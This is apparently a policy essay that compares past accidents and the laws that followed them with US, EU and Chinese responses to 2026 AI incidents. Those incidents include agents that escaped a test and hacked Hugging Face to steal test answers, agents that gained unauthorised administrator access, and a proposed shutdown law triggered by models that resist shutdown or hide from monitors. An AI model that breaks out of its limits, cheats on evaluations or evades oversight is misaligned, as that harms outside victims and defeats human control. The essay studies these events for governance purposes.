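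Oil spills changed policy much faster. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for them. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and by August 1990 Congress had passed a law that made shippers liable and phased in double hulls. The spill itself killed no one, but it changed policy more than many deadly hurricanes have. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already well organised when nuclear accidents happened, so those accidents led to more argument than agreement.

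### Thalidomide and a bill that was already waiting

Thalidomide, a German sedative sold from 1956, caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. It harmed 8,000 to 10,000 children worldwide, according to *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interview with its historian, John Swann. The United States had only about 17 cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

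Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their high prices. In 1961 he introduced a bill to regulate the industry more tightly. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

By late 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to the birth defects. In spring 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen affected children in Europe, told Congress about them, but little happened beyond a few newspaper reports. In July Kefauver's staff gave the *Washington Post* the story of how Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market. The *Post* ran it on the front page, other papers followed, and Kennedy signed a version of Kefauver's bill in October.

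Congress could have learned most of the same facts in April. But the public did not read about a heroine and a narrow escape until July, when people who were trying to pass a bill supplied the story.

The new law did not closely match the accident. A 1938 law already required drugs to be safe, and Kelsey had used it to keep thalidomide off the American market. The main new requirement was that drugs also had to work. Two other changes fitted the accident better. The law gave the FDA more control over drug trials, after the American licensee had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigation". It also ended a rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days. But Congress dropped Kefauver's price controls, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, even though prices had prompted his effort.

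The 1938 law had a similar history. Reformers' bills were stuck in Congress until October 1937, when about 100 people died after taking a medicine that a company had dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

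After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission, which blamed the operators' training, the equipment and the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. The industry set up its own inspection body that December. But the government left most of the country's roughly 70 reactors running. The undamaged reactor at the plant restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, and in 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it to supply Microsoft's data centres.

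The accident did more damage to the industry's future. By 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). CNAS also cites an analysis linking the accident to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because American utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

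Opponents of nuclear power were well organised in 1979 and proposed a simple remedy, a moratorium. They lost partly because the revolution in Iran had just disrupted oil supplies, and Carter wanted the country to depend less on imported fuel. Nuclear power is the closest of the three cases to AI, because the government considered the technology important to national strength. The government responded by making the reactors safer and keeping them running.

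### Germany after Fukushima

Germany's centre-left government passed a law in 2002 to end nuclear power by about 2021. Angela Merkel's government amended it in autumn 2010 to extend the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, according to AP (2011). The change allowed two of the oldest reactors, which should have closed in late 2010, to run until 2018 (Global Issues, *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany*, 2011).

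An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011 and set off meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next day, 50,000 people formed a human chain near Stuttgart in a protest that campaigners had planned before the earthquake, according to Physics Today's *Germany shuts aging reactors in the wake of Japan’s earthquake* (2011). On 14 March, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended extensions to the operating lives of Germany's reactors for three months, but still said the country could not do without nuclear energy. On 15 March, she ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid. An eighth was already out of service, and the eight had a combined capacity of 8,336 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Billion-euro nuclear shutdown in Germany* (2011).

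*Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), written that week at the Polish research centre OSW, called the measures "mainly a PR trick" to calm voters before elections. If that was their purpose, they failed. On 27 March Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens took over. At the end of May her government agreed to close every reactor by 2022. The eight reactors that had been temporarily halted never restarted, perhaps because restarting them would have required a new and unpopular decision.

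The legal basis for the March order was weak. German courts later ruled that the order against one plant, Biblis, was unlawful because officials had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. The Constitutional Court upheld the permanent phase-out but required partial compensation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government settled in March 2021, when the cost could no longer influence the decision. The settlement was about €2.428 billion, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*.

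The United States, France and Russia kept their reactors running after the same accident, so the accident alone can't explain what Germany did. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, an opposition party that was gaining votes from the issue, and an old phase-out plan that the government could return to.

### Five conditions and their exceptions

| | US drug law, 1962 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Germany, 2011 |
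|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Thousands of children, nearly all abroad | None | Thousands in Japan, nearly all from the tsunami |
| Clear blame | One drug | Operators, equipment and the regulator | No German company |
| Prepared remedy | Kefauver's bill | Better training and equipment, or a moratorium | The 2002 phase-out |
| Substitutes | Other sedatives | Scarce during an oil shortage | Other power stations and imports |
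| Nearest major election | Four weeks after the law | 19 months after the accident | 12 days after the order |
| Result | Stricter approval of all new drugs | Stricter rules, reactors kept running | Oldest reactors shut, then all of them |

Visible victims help an accident get attention, but a government can act without any in its own country, as Germany did. Victims also aren't always enough to make a government act, since the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first fatal crash.

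Establishing what was to blame for an accident can protect an industry as well as harm it. Investigators at Three Mile Island found faults that companies could repair, which gave the government a reason to keep reactors open. The cause of the Fukushima accident hardly mattered in Germany because, although an earthquake as strong as Japan's was very unlikely there, people no longer trusted experts' assurances about unlikely accidents.

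The two governments that took the strongest action both used plans that already existed when the accident became news, even where the plan was poorly suited to the accident. A prepared plan can still fail for lack of support, as the American moratorium did in 1979. If several plans are ready, officials will probably choose the one that is least burdensome for them.

Substitutes made Germany's decision much easier because they kept the electricity supply running. Japan, the main exception, had relied on nuclear power for more than a quarter of its electricity, yet by May 2012 all its reactors were offline, and it paid heavily for imported gas. Public fear and local governments' reluctance to allow restarts outweighed the expense for several years.

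Governments are more likely to act when an election is near only if voters want action. Germans wanted old reactors shut, but politicians facing an election have tended to delay closing banks. The effect of election timing is also hard to test in the United States, because Congress faces an election every two years and almost any accident happens fairly close to one.

Three famous cases can't show how often accidents lead to action. They also differ from AI, where the fear that most restrains governments is that a rival state will gain a military lead. No rival stood to gain one when the United States tested drugs more carefully or Germany shut its reactors.

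### The hope for an AI warning shot

Some people who want governments to restrain AI expect little to happen until there is a warning shot, an incident that reveals the danger while there is still time to act. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked another company, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said the world should take it "as a warning shot to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

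The argument for expecting governments to act after an accident is that campaigners can then ask for a response to something that happened, rather than asking politicians to accept losses that are certain now to prevent a harm nobody has seen. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* adds that an accident with fairly little damage can still produce a large public reaction. This is more encouraging for people who want stricter rules than for those who want a halt.

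*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that governments may act on AI without a disaster. Politicians could wait for most past accidents to happen before acting because their own lives weren't at risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion. A commenter replied that most people change their beliefs through vivid experience rather than abstract predictions, although a realistic story or film might have the same effect as a real accident.

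The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because governments that understood the bomb early built it as fast as they could. After the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on terms.

### Why a warning might not work

People can explain a warning away. The essayist Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, a developer can describe the same event as a minor bug that it has already fixed. OpenAI's account of the July incident, relayed by Lawfare, offers a similarly calm reading, in which the models were trying to cheat on their test and did not set out to attack anyone. That reading is accurate but not very comforting, since the hack still happened.

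People can also get used to warnings. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that several earlier hacks by AI systems should have prepared officials for the July incident, but that most people ignored them. It suggests that the July incident got attention partly because the AI companies told the public it mattered, while the earlier reports came from small security firms or appeared deep in technical documents. The thalidomide case supports this, since the same facts had far more effect once Kefauver's staff presented them well. Public alarm may therefore depend on disclosures by the companies it would hurt.

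A government may also take a warning seriously and do the wrong thing. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) proposes that a useful warning must, among other things, come early enough, happen suddenly, shock people, and lead them to blame AI and oppose its further development. An AI-designed pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments would want more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but officials might respond by buying AI for defence. Military successes with AI would make armies want more of it.

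Seeing AI development as a race makes governments more reluctant to act after an accident. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States spent heavily to catch up. If officials see an AI accident mainly as evidence of the technology's power, they may conclude that they need more of it before China gets it.

Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that a clear warning will come. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and companies could blame its user or say that a smarter model would have been safer. But today's models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might attempt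 an escape that it can't complete. Such a failed attempt now seems fairly likely, though it is harder to say how much people could learn from it about a far more capable system.

The same essay gives two examples of governments learning badly from disasters. Covid could have led countries to ban the riskiest virus experiments, whether or not a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, but most such research was still going on in August 2025. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that prepared politicians could use even a minor AI disaster to stop the race to superintelligence. This is consistent with Kingdon's theory, though Iraq is a less comfortable example of it than the drug law.

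The chance that warning shots lead to strong action depends heavily on whether people get used to them. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident has a 60% chance of being blamed on AI, then a 50% chance of turning officials against further development, and then a 50% chance of finding a workable proposal ready. It would lead to strong action 15% of the time. The chance that at least one of four such incidents leads to action would be 48% if all were equally likely to do so, but about 26% if each were half as likely as the one before. Having a proposal ready every time would raise the first incident's chance from 15% to 30%, and campaigners and officials can do more about that beforehand than about the other two steps.

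## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Some campaigners saw this as the warning shot they had been expecting. The US government had shown less than six weeks earlier that it could act within a day, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models over a problem that had harmed nobody. It issued no such order to OpenAI, and in September it rejected a call from the heads of leading laboratories for a coordinated slowdown.

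### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

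On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had cleared for wider release about two weeks before the disclosure, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete their cybersecurity tests.

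Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. One of its recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In September, reports linked AI agents to US government sites. Bot Mutiny, which tracks such incidents, lists access to a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older Americans, among the cases involving OpenAI's agents.

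### Monitoring, private talks and bills

The White House first responded publicly by saying it was monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). By 5 August it was working with the companies on secret safety measures. The companies suggested ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts, and members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

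Members of Congress also proposed laws, including the July bill that would let the government shut down rogue models. Other proposals dealt with biological and nuclear risks or would have banned superintelligent AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by mid-September congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plans.

Experts and AI workers wanted governments to do more. Mehta (2026), of the Washington think tank CSIS, argued in *Out of Bounds* that the incident exposed deep flaws in the laboratories' security and in government oversight of AI. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They believed a company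 that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors, so they wanted governments to apply the same rules to every company and verify compliance.

In 2026 many of the people building AI wanted the government to restrain it, which removed one of the usual obstacles to government action. This was unusual for people in an industry that had just had an accident. Drug companies, for example, had opposed stricter rules even as the thalidomide story spread.

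### Why officials acted in June but not in July

If officials had responded only to the harm done, they would have been stricter in July than in June. In the June case, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported an attack that used it. In the July case, OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Break-in at Hugging Face, July |
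|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | None reported | A company hacked |
| Source of the danger | Users who might misuse the model | The developer's own agents |
| Where the model was | In customers' hands | In a test |
| State of the danger when officials acted | Flaw still open | Intrusion already over |
| Possible gain for a rival state | Access to a hacking tool | None obvious |
| Public response | Legal order within about a day | Monitoring and talks |

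The government issued no public order against OpenAI or Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was, so this is fairly good evidence that favouritism doesn't explain the lack of action against OpenAI. However, OpenAI's incident became public first, and officials would have found it awkward to punish Anthropic for similar conduct after letting OpenAI off.

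The difference between a released product and an internal test explains more. Even if Lutnick had sent OpenAI a letter like the one in June, the company's American staff could have continued the tests. To stop them, the government would have needed OpenAI's agreement or a new and legally uncertain use of the Defense Production Act. Criminal law would not have helped much, because the main American law against hacking generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access.

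However, Sol was already a product. The Commerce Department could have restricted it as it had restricted Fable 5, at least until OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Officials had recently approved Sol after testing it, so restricting it again would have raised questions about their judgement. They may also have thought the version on sale was safer than the one in the test.

Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion, so an emergency order would have come too late to stop it. That is a good reason not to cut the power to a data centre, but it does not justify letting similar tests continue without new safeguards. The FAA made a comparable choice when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. A better argument for leniency is that harsh treatment might discourage other developers from disclosing their incidents. Officials could have addressed that concern by requiring every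 developer to make its tests safer, whether or not it had reported an escape.

Concern about helping a rival state probably mattered too. In June, officials feared that an adversary would use an American model. By contrast, an agent that cheats on its test gives China no advantage, and restricting OpenAI's research could help China catch up. With so few cases, this explanation is hard to separate from the legal one, since export controls exist mainly to keep technology from rivals.

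### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the leading developers to slow down together. According to Garekar, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and concentrate on safety before going further.

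He also thought one company acting voluntarily would not be enough. He asked democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. He was therefore not proposing that the United States stop while China continued.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. These men run competing companies, and some have criticised one another for years. The most prominent dissenter was Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He considers the risks overblown, and a slowdown might leave his company's chips unsold.

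### Why the administration refused

President Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that he wanted to keep America's lead over China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a slowdown.

The concern about China had some basis. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies didn't, the United States could lose a lead that was probably only months long. Other governments also showed little interest in cooperating. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that within days, Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

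But this is an argument against slowing down unilaterally, and Amodei had proposed negotiations. Chinese state media did not take the idea seriously, which made success less likely but did not show how Beijing would respond to a formal American offer. Trump also said later that month that the United States was leading "by a lot", and he treated this as a reason not to pause, even though a large lead makes a pause safer.

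Trump also denied that the danger was real. He said that "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). In a phone call with Huang at a conference on 14 September, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

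If a government sincerely thinks a danger is small, its inaction isn't a sign of reluctance. Trump's disbelief may be sincere, and forecasts of AI taking over the internet are very uncertain. But his administration had withdrawn two models over their hacking abilities and asked OpenAI to limit a third, so at least some officials took the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks seriously, even if they doubted that an AI system would ever act against its makers on a large scale.

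David Sacks thought Amodei's proposal looked like regulatory capture at the expense of newer competitors. He added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they would face large legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump was suspicious for a different reason, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

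These suspicions conflict. If regulation would bankrupt the leading companies, they are unlikely to be seeking it to entrench themselves. Fear of the legal claims is a plausible motive, but a company would have that fear only if it thought its products might do serious damage, so this motive is no reason to think the danger is invented.

Sacks's best argument was that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could stop, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI did something like this two weeks later, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model.

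A company can make its own models safer this way, but it can't slow the whole industry. If five developers are about level and one pauses for three months, the other four will still reach the next dangerous capability at about the same time. All five could agree to pause together, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, so the five might need the government's permission.

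Congress did not act either, although the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away and public opinion was turning against AI. The warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Voters who disliked data centres had not made a slowdown a major election demand, and a member of Congress who supported one would have had to oppose the president or dispute the claim that China was about to catch up.

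### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month for a three-day summit, which gave Trump a chance to ask for mutual restraint. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Associated Press' *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). They announced no limits on AI development. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

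A quick message through the channel could prevent retaliation if an American AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital, and Beijing mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack. But governments use such a channel after something has gone wrong. Neither country would learn from it whether the other had slowed down, which is what a government afraid of being overtaken would most need to know.

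*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi took a more cautious tone than Trump, saying that AI must develop under human control. The remark committed China to nothing, so it is weak evidence that Xi would accept a slowdown. Trump made his attitude clearer on 29 September, when he said that he hadn't wanted to do much with China "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

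That reasoning makes agreement difficult whichever country is ahead, because the leader can conclude that it has no need to bargain. Both would have a strong reason to negotiate only if they were level, or if they feared the technology more than they feared each other.

### The White House accord

On the morning of the same day, 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He then met the heads of the AI companies at the White House, and by the evening he had posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI had signed.

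The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to examine the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The standards also include protection against AI gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), and this part at least responds directly to the summer's break-ins.

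Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. It leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord's main weakness was that it gave officials no new power to stop a company that ignored safety warnings. This became obvious on the day the companies signed it. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that afternoon that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have made such warnings harder to ignore, but the executives could have ignored the auditor too. Robin Jia, a computer scientist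 at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing and warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force must therefore both promote American AI and judge whether that AI has become dangerous, much as the FAA once had to promote aviation while regulating it.

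### Europe investigates

The European Union has gone further than the United States in questioning the companies in public. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the European Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect the next day. Its AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the requests in October.

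By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and it could open formal investigations that month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. If Anthropic's 2026 sales were twice its first-half revenue, the maximum fine would be about $970 million, which is small for a company of its size. The Act also lets the Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, which would be a more serious threat.

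*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Some argue that its research exemption excludes such tests. If they are right, the EU has strong powers over a model on sale but few over the same company's experiments, where the break-ins began. China's rules on generative AI have a similar gap.

Europe's firmness is weak evidence of how it would treat a leading developer of its own, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American and fining them would not hurt a European champion. France and Germany were much more protective when they thought the AI Act threatened Mistral and Aleph Alpha. European governments were willing to investigate American companies, but in September they also ruled out halting AI development.

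### The NSA asks for a pause

In early December it emerged that the US government had itself asked for a pause, though only in research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Some weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their work in this area and leave any further research to a small team working closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the *New York Times* report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

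Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had surprised the agency by telling officials that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that might help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

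On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer official standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

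The statement defended testing as a way to give defenders time, and did not mention a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This resembles the argument Trump had used against the two companies in September. The companies' two positions are compatible, because in September they wanted rules that would also bind their rivals. But the statement suggests that AI companies also find a rival's progress a persuasive reason to continue when they are asked to stop alone.

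In this case, as in June, fear of China was a reason for the government to restrict American companies, because a thief could use the results against the United States. The pause was also a small burden, since it affected one kind of research and no product on sale. The NSA had its own reasons to want few people to see the findings, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

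Publicity would have done more damage. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, and Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and companies then coordinated their statements to calm people. Clayton reminded the companies that they had committed in the White House accord to act responsibly, so officials were already using the accord to put public pressure on them.

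VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the government was restraining developers in private while refusing to do so in public. Secret restraint avoids upsetting investors and spares the president from seeming to hold America back. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain why officials objected to them. They may have feared what the models would do by themselves, or only what China and criminals would do with them.

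## Rules and arrangements that make action more likely

American officials improvised most of their responses to the AI incidents of 2026, using an export-control letter in June, private talks in July and a voluntary accord in September. Legislators can settle some of these choices before the next incident. They can require officials to act when a stated condition is met, or make a halt less damaging, so that officials have less reason to avoid it. Banking has had such rules since 1991, when Congress rewrote the law on failing banks after the savings-and-loan crisis.

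### Prompt corrective action

Before 1991, American supervisors had wide discretion over when to act against a weak bank, which made it easy to wait. The new rules, called prompt corrective action, commit supervisors in advance to a response based on a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. Supervisors must sort banks into five categories and treat them more severely as their capital shrinks, according to *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

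| Category | Capital as a share of assets, with safer assets counting for less | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter orders, such as replacing managers |
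| Critically undercapitalised | A simpler measure of capital falls to 2% of all assets | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Supervisors can miss the 90-day deadline only if the bank's main supervisor and the FDIC agree to the delay and record why another course of action would better protect the insurance fund. This makes officials accountable for delaying.

The financial crisis of 2007–2010 was the first severe test of these rules. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed and 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 had recovered.

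All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without first entering the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process cut losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks for comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites research that found the average loss rate was higher than before 1991, though the severity of the crisis may explain the increase.

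The main problem was that the trigger came too late. *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* (Peek and Rosengren, 1996) had warned that capital is a lagging indicator. Borrowers stop paying well before a bank's capital falls. Most of the failed banks had been on a supervisor's watch list for more than a year, yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days. *History of the Eighties* reports that supervisors in the 1980s had mostly restricted troubled banks earlier than the 1991 rules would have required.

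Once a bank reached the trigger, the rules seem to have worked better. A review by the regulators' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that supervisors had applied them appropriately. Federal regulators told GAO that the rules helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure not to. Pre-commitment therefore probably shortened the last stage of delay, but supervisors still hesitated when they had a choice. Some officials told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. This is discouraging for AI because every leading developer is large.

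### Living wills

A 2010 law requires the largest American banks to write "living wills", plans to wind themselves down in bankruptcy without public money. These plans address the fear that closing a giant bank would damage the whole economy. Regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks in 2016, and later restricted Wells Fargo's growth for several months until it improved its plan.

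Nobody knows whether living wills have reduced delay in the United States, because no American bank of that size has failed since. The Swiss experience is not encouraging. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the authorities had a plan for winding it down, but they feared that using it would set off a wider crisis, so they arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees instead.

### What could trigger action against an AI developer

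No single number measures an AI model's danger as capital measures a bank's cushion. Several weaker measures are available.

| Possible trigger | What officials would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | Records of chip use | A cheap model can also be dangerous |
| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | Results from government testers | Developers can train a model to do well on the test |
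| Unauthorised access to an outside system | Security logs and victims' reports | The harm has already begun |
| Missed deadline for reporting or repairing a fault | The calendar | The delay may concern a minor fault |

Legal thresholds based on training cost go out of date quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the $100 million threshold in California's SB 1047. Months after legislators passed the bill, DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model reportedly cost less than $6 million.

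Unauthorised access is much easier to establish than danger in general. A rule triggered by it would have applied to both OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. But like bank capital, unauthorised access is a late signal, so a good rule would also use test scores that give earlier warning.

Earlier warnings bring more false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so only about a third of the alarms are correct. If a two-week suspension costs $500 million and prevents all the harm, it is worthwhile when a dangerous model would otherwise do at least $1.6 billion of damage. Closing the developer, at a cost of $100 billion, would be worthwhile only if the damage exceeded about $311 billion. An automatic rule therefore suits a short suspension much better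 than a closure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create a federal shutdown power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

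The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to slow or shut down a model after any of these events:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
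- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that it had obeyed the order. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't respond within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaking an emergency order. Even $20 million is less than a quarter of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026, so a fine alone might not make a company obey. The attorney general could also ask a court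 to enforce the order.

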